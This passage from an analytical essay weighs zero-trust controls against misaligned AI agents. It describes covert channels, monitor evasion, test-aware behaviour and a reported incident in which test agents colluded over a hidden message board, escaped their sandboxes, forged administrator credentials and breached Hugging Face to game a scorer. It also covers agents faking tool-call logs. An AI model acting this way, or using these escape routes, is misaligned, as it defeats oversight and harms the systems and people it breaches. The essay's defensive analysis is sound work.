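A model update can make the old baseline unreliable. The new version may call tools in a different order or read more documents before acting, which would set off a burst of false alarms. Rose and colleagues expect a tuning phase when an organisation first deploys zero trust, in which administrators adjust criteria that wrongly block people. Administrators would face similar pressure to loosen the thresholds after a model update. If a company replaces its model every 90 days and needs 30 days to learn a new baseline, it spends a third of the year without a reliable one. It could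 run both versions on the same invoices and investigate where they differ. This would reveal changes in behaviour, but not a flaw that both versions share.

Variety in an agent's work also makes a baseline less sensitive. The accounts-payable agent may read 40 supplier records on most days and 600 on the day someone asks it to investigate late payments. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their 150 clusters with one, the share of harmful sessions that Skynet caught fell from 94.8% to 65.6%. A detector evidently needs many patterns of normal behaviour to handle varied work, but a harmful session may go unnoticed if it resembles any of them.

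Some harm doesn't produce a pattern. The agent can send out the supplier records in one email on a day when it sends 50 others, and that email may be the first thing it does differently from an agent with the right goals.

### Whether tests give a fairer baseline

A company could build the baseline before deployment, from test sessions that people have checked, to try to avoid learning what is normal from a misaligned agent's own work. That baseline would be a fair basis for comparison only if the agent behaved in tests as it later behaves at work.

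Models increasingly suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that models sometimes behaved differently when someone was monitoring them.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not change its behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect of this suspicion with a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line told it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work as very tentative, and real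 tests rarely include such an explicit statement.

Anthropic's audit found that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct a behavioural baseline for the effect of test awareness.

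A baseline that makes an agent look better behaved than it is might still help reveal a problem. Suppose an agent took shortcuts in 7% of its tests and takes them in 34% of its real sessions. An auditor who checked 30 real sessions would expect about two shortcuts but find about ten. This comparison doesn't depend on a verdict about any single session, so it avoids most of the base-rate problem. However, the auditor has to be able to recognise a shortcut, and a check of 30 sessions would almost certainly miss an agent that does harm in one session out of 10,000.

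The harder case is a system that can both deceive and recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) warns that such a system could look benign during evaluation and behave differently once deployed. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internals, because its behaviour in tests may not be enough to judge it.

### Limits that someone declares in advance

A company can write down what an agent may do and watch for violations, instead of learning what the agent usually does. In November 2026, Li and colleagues published AEGIS, a system that takes this approach for agents on shared supercomputers. They call it behavioural attestation, because the machine supplies signed evidence of what the agent did and a verifier compares that evidence with the declared limits.

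Each job has a profile that covers its files, network addresses, tools, running time and memory, and whether it may share data with other projects or agents. A person can write the profile or start from a template, or a language model can infer it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job, so an attacker can't substitute a looser one.

A small program in the operating system then monitors six kinds of system call, the requests that software must make to open, read or write a file, connect to a network, send data or start another program. Every second, AEGIS sends the verifier a signed record of these calls, so the evidence doesn't depend on what the agent writes about itself. AEGIS slows the job for a minor violation, and for a critical one it ends the job and revokes its credentials.

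Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four kinds of attack. In three, the hostile instructions came from a shared data file, a temporary folder that another user's job could write to, or a compromised tool. In the fourth, several agents cooperated to smuggle data out. Without a list of known attack text, AEGIS caught three of the four by checking limits and looking for suspicious exchanges between agents. With the list, it caught all four. A simpler system that analysed each agent's behaviour separately caught none, although Li and colleagues built that system themselves for the comparison.

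AEGIS raised no false alarms on six benign workflows with a total of 42 actions. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if AEGIS wrongly flagged 39% of benign workflows, it would have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on six.

It also worked quickly on real hardware, typically detecting each attack about half a second after it began, when between 50 and 519 bytes had left the system. That is a good result for large scientific datasets, but an accounts department could lose 15 international bank account numbers in 519 bytes.

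All four attacks made hijacked agents do something that AEGIS had a specific check for, such as opening a forbidden file or contacting an unapproved address. A misaligned agent that paid an approved supplier for chairs that never arrived would not trigger such a check. Li and colleagues accept that their guarantee is only as strong as the profile. Unlike a learned baseline, declared limits don't depend on the agent's past behaviour and still apply after a model update.

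Limits that are too coarse can also produce many false alarms. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed logs from the AgentDojo benchmark through rules about types of action, such as moving money or sending email. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of benign runs. On banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of the attacks but also 79.2% of the benign runs, because legitimate banking tasks also involve moving money.

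The same study also reports when the alarm came, which is unusual. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically only one call earlier. In 17.7% the first alarm came at that call, and in 29.9% no rule fired at all. An alarm at the harmful call is still in time if the gateway holds the call until the check finishes, but too late if the check only writes to a log.

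### Measuring the loss before the alarm

Researchers could also use the simulated accounts department, with its one loyal model and one that has a hidden goal, to test how well baselines work. They would give the same detector three different learning periods: one of the loyal agent's work, one of the misaligned agent's own work, and one of checked tests from before deployment. The detector would then watch the misaligned agent for 200 working days, with a model update halfway through. It would also watch the loyal agent do the same tasks, none of which should appear in the learning period, so that it couldn't succeed by recognising the task.

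The researchers should limit every detector to the same number of alarms, perhaps ten a day, because a small team can investigate that many properly. They should run AEGIS-style limits under the same conditions, both alone and combined with each baseline.

The result to report is how much money the agent diverts before an alarm leads someone to stop it. The detection rate can mislead, because a detector that catches 19 thefts of $500 and misses one of $60,000 has a detection rate of 95%, but the thefts it caught account for only 14% of the money.

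If the detector stopped the agent with the wrong goal early, even after learning from that agent's own work, a baseline would give the company protection that narrow permissions don't. If the detector could do this only after learning from the loyal agent, the company would have to know which agent was loyal before it could build the baseline.

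## Whether the enforcement layer holds against capable agents acting together

Payment caps, short-lived permissions and declared limits work only if every action that matters passes through an enforcement point and the agent cannot change that point or the component that instructs it. If the accounts-payable agent bypasses the enforcement point, its $60,000 limit no longer applies and it can take whatever the payment system can pay.

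Suppose the company has $20 million in its bank account, and let b be the chance that the agent gets around the gate while it holds its grant. The expected loss is then at most

(1 − b) × $60,000 + b × $20,000,000.

If b is only 0.3%, the second term is $60,000, about as large as the first. Halving the grant would reduce the total by only a quarter. A company that has already cut an agent's permissions to the task may therefore gain more by strengthening the gate than by cutting them further.

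### What NIST says about a subverted gate

The first threat to zero trust that Rose and colleagues list is subversion of the decision process. No connection opens without the policy engine and the policy administrator, so whoever controls them controls access to everything behind them. Someone with permission to edit the engine's rules may make an unapproved change or a mistake. A compromised policy administrator could open a connection that the engine would have refused. Rose and colleagues recommend monitoring both components, logging every configuration change and auditing the logs.

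An audit deters an employee who fears getting caught, but it is less effective against an agent that can make 300 payments in ten minutes, and even less effective if the agent can edit the log.

Rose and colleagues also expected AI software to help run the decision components, sometimes in place of a human administrator. They considered its errors the biggest risk, since it might mistake an attack for normal activity or vice versa. An outsider might also trick the software, or steal the simple key it uses to log in, where a person would need multi-factor authentication. A misaligned AI administrator could do harm without making an error or being compromised by an outsider. If the agent that tunes the payment rules runs on the same model as the agent that makes the payments, one flaw in training could affect both.

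### The confinement problem

Even an intact gate may not be enough, because a program can communicate by means that nobody thought of as communication. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to keep it from passing the data to the program's owner. An operating system can stop the program from writing the data to a file or sending it in a message. But the program could also hide information in the bill it sends the customer, or lock and unlock a file in a pattern that another program is watching. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that an observer can read the message from the machine's speed. Lampson called this last kind of channel covert, because it wasn't designed to carry information at all.

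Covert channels are often slow, but supplier records are small enough to leak through them. An international bank account number has at most 34 letters and digits, or about 176 bits. At one bit per second, an agent could leak one account number in three minutes and all 12,000 in about 24 days.

Lampson's strictest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. Few useful programs can work that way, so he added a rule that if a confined program calls another program, the customer must either trust the second program or confine it too. An AI agent constantly calls other programs, so each tool it uses must be trustworthy or confined, and so must every service that the tool uses.

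### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke out of an environment that did not satisfy Lampson's rule. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

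OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. About 1,200 of them found one another on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, these agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to several clusters of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

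No person directed the attack. Many of the agents had an impossible task. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions. On either account the agents were cheating on a test, and they gained nothing by it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had the correct answer, and that the extra check they were trying to defeat didn't exist in the company's version of the scorer.

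The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others. Of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was well under way, more than 90% quickly took part.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. One of its teams noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 an alert led responders to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. On July 5 OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service, which it rebuilt. The tests resumed two days later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not learn of the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their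 models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Which assumption failed

Credential scope was the first control to fail. OpenAI gave many agents the same valid credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents used this access to build the original message board in May, and OpenAI says they did so "without exploiting a vulnerability". Because they shared one credential, the service could not use it to tell them apart or to cut off one agent without cutting off the rest.

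Mediation failed next. OpenAI's network controls blocked the agents' direct attempts to reach the internet, but they did not confine the package service, which had its own connection for downloading software. The agents found ways to make the service send requests for them, which was another instance of the confused deputy problem.

The isolation around individual agents also failed on July 9, when two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that surrounded their sandboxes.

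The agents then reached the layer that decides who gets access. On July 13 they obtained the key that the package service used to sign administrator credentials, so they could issue themselves unauthorized credentials that looked genuine. On July 19, agents in a separate test, running on a different model, found material the earlier agents had left behind. They used it to regain administrator access and then took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. A gate that checks only a credential's signature would approve every request made with credentials the agents issued themselves.

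Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked the record of a tool call, though every case they saw was a small and obvious experiment. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the investigators received different records from the ones the monitors use.

The investigators also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyse most of the material, because there was far too much for three people to read. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. Rose and colleagues saw a similar danger in handing security work to software agents, but here the software may also be biased towards the party it is investigating.

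### Why contact between agents weakens layered defences

Security engineers usually protect against a flaw in one control by adding a second control behind it. How much this helps depends heavily on whether the attackers can share what they find.

Suppose 1,200 agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way through any given layer, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them gets through a single layer is

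1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

If there are three such layers in a row and the agents can't communicate, a single agent has to find all three flaws, and the chance that any of the 1,200 does is about one in 830,000. If they share every discovery, the group needs only one success per layer, and its chance of getting through all three is 0.7³, or about 34%.

The real figures will differ, but the gap is so large that preventing contact between agents deserves as much attention as preventing escape. OpenAI argues that a group facing several independent controls must defeat them all at the same time, but in July the agents worked in stages over several days, building on what others had broken. Extra layers are much more useful if breaking the first one sets off an alarm and somebody responds before the agents break the second.

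Wijk and colleagues also describe agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing the test, because the results would help the other agents. A defence that relies on each agent protecting its own score wouldn't have stopped them.

Agents that can communicate can also combine their permissions. A company might let one agent add suppliers and another pay them, so that neither alone can pay an invented supplier. If the two can communicate, their joint blast radius equals that of one agent with both permissions.

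### Anthropic's weakened sandbox and its own failures

The enforcement layer has less to block when agents don't try to escape. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded whether its models took advantage. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

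That is a large improvement in the models' inclinations, though they may have recognised that they were being tested. It doesn't show how strong a normal sandbox is, because Anthropic made this one weak on purpose. A rate of 3.1% is also too high for a large group. If 1,200 agents behaved as Mythos 5.2 did, about 37 would reach outside, and in July a single agent's discovery was often enough for hundreds of others.

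Anthropic's account of its own containment failures, published in May 2026, is more informative about the gate. According to ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines* (2026), the widely used isolation software held in every deployment Anthropic describes, while the parts Anthropic built around it failed. In the leak from Claude Cowork, for example, the virtual machine worked, but the company's own network filter let the files out. Researchers also reported three cases in which the enforcement step came too late, because Claude Code acted on a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project.

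Anthropic also found that a gate is easier to get around if it can grant exceptions. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides how to handle each command, and a persuasive prompt or a tired user can lead it to run something without protection. The first version of Cowork put the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and no component could make an exception. However, Cowork was unusable when the machine failed to start, and the isolation prevented customers' security software from seeing what the agent was doing. A company may therefore have to give up some monitoring to get stronger isolation.

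Relying on mature components is sensible, but their good record is mostly against human attackers. OpenAI's package service was an established product from an outside vendor, yet the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack its new containment. The models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate across isolated tasks.

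### Delegation chains

Agents also work together with permission, when one hands part of a job to another. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) addresses what should happen to the other agents in such a chain when one goes wrong. If those agents hold ordinary credentials, the credentials stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them.

Suppose a coordinating agent gives a batch of invoices to a matching agent, which asks a payment agent to pay them. Let D be the set of operations delegated to the payment agent, which can't include anything that an agent above it lacked. The set it can use at time t is

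E(t) = D ∩ C(t) ∩ K(t).

C(t) contains what the current containment mode allows on this branch of the work. K(t) contains what the policy allows, given the reported condition of the payment agent and the relevant agents above it. Since E(t) is always part of D, the payment agent's authority can shrink and later recover, but it can never exceed what it was given.

A branch can be in normal, restricted or "jail" mode. Jail mode blocks sensitive operations and may block all operations. If a monitor flags the coordinating agent, the payment agent might still be allowed to read invoices but not to pay them, even though its own credentials have not changed. If the payment agent is flagged for reading a poisoned invoice, the policy engine reassesses any action by the agents above it that depends on its work. Other branches continue to operate. If a required report is missing or out of date, the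 engine refuses the request.

This rule is useful for spreading an alarm, but Khan and Syed have only worked through examples by hand and haven't tested it on live agents. They assume that an outside monitor has already detected the problem. They also assume that the decision and enforcement components are trustworthy and that agents can't bypass them.

If a policy restricts a whole chain of agents whenever a monitor flags one, a false alarm about one agent restricts the others too. In a chain of five agents, if the monitor wrongly flags each agent in 1% of sessions, about 4.9% of honest sessions are restricted.

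Agent-ZTA would probably have done little about the July message board, because the agents there weren't delegating through any official system. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled, nine had received work that traced back to it. A trusted delegation record would have contained none of these links, so flagging that agent would not have restricted the agents working for it. To cover this case, the company would have to treat agents as connected whenever they can write to the same service.

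### What a 35-second halt adds

OpenAI has since concentrated on stopping the model itself. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research workload in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room goes down, the models stop.

A halt stops an agent from thinking, so the agent can't come up with another request, as it can when an access check refuses one. A halt works equally well whether the agent's credentials are genuine, stolen or forged, so it is a useful backstop when agents have taken over the system that issues credentials. Stopping by default also prevents agents from avoiding a halt by crashing the halt mechanism, which would otherwise be the simplest attack. An agent might still avoid a halt by feeding Control Room false information.

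In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now takes place without an internet connection, and that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The offline rule is an unusually strict form of least privilege, and a company can't apply it to an agent that has to email suppliers.

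The automatic stop may matter more than the 35 seconds. An accounts-payable agent that makes a payment every two seconds could make 17 more in that time, worth up to $85,000. But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to intervene. Under the plan OpenAI published in August, staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The payment agent would have used up its 300 payments in the first ten minutes. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September an agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours.

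OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, since the July agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its methods, so the claim is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch the next group of agents, which may behave differently or write less.

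Halting an agent doesn't undo what it has already set up. In July, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, which would otherwise have remained after the agents were halted.

### Whether zero trust failed or was missing

Readers will disagree about whether these events show that zero trust failed against capable agents or that OpenAI had not fully applied it. The table sorts the main failures by whether a stricter version of the same design would have prevented them.

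| What happened | Whether stricter zero trust would have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Agents wrote messages with a shared credential | Yes, by giving each agent its own identity and read-only access |
| Agents built a second board without logging in at all | Yes, by authenticating every request |
| The package service reached the internet for them | Probably, by restricting the service as tightly as the agents |
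| Agents took over the virtual machines around their sandboxes | No, though segmentation could limit what they reached next |
| Agents issued their own administrator credentials | Not once they had the signing key |

The first three rows favour the view that OpenAI hadn't fully applied the design. The company largely agrees, writing in its report that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever. It had also switched off several safeguards for the test. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its previous level when the instructions and surrounding software that customers get were restored. That result reflects how the models behave rather than how well the gates work.

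Events after the July 5 repair favour the other view. Responders had removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the routes they knew about, but agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. Zero trust requires an organisation to distrust every requester, but that offers little protection once a requester controls the component that decides whether to grant access.

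So incomplete zero trust explains how the incident began better than how far the agents got. The "not fully applied" reading is also weak because, if it is used to explain every breach, no breach can be evidence against the design.

To avoid this, someone would have to set the standard in advance. An outside team could check an environment against the seven tenets, list every service the agents can reach, and certify it. Researchers would then release capable agents that they know will try to get out, and let them communicate in half of the trials. They would record whether each breach came from a departure from the certified design or from a new flaw in the software that enforces it. If nearly all the breaches came from departures, and stopped once engineers corrected them, the problem would be in deployment. If new flaws kept appearing at a steady rate after every repair, access control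 could not be the last line of defence.

OpenAI's October exercise comes closest so far to testing this. It gives some support to the view that the design itself has limits, because the company had strengthened its containment after July and its models still found ways through. But the result is also consistent with a good security process, which should find flaws before work resumes. Deciding between these readings would require knowing how much computing the models needed for each breach, and whether that amount rose from one round of repairs to the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing a frontier training run, and figures like these would belong in that documentation.

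The test would need many agents, because 1,200 agents in contact with one another count as one trial. Sixty such groups, or 72,000 agents, without a breach would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 5% of groups get out. Just studying the records of the July incident cost Wijk and colleagues about $400,000 in model use. A cheaper start would be to repeat the July evaluation offline with one correction at a time, beginning with separate credentials, and record how far the agents get. OpenAI has locked away the model that led the break-in, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and is still available.
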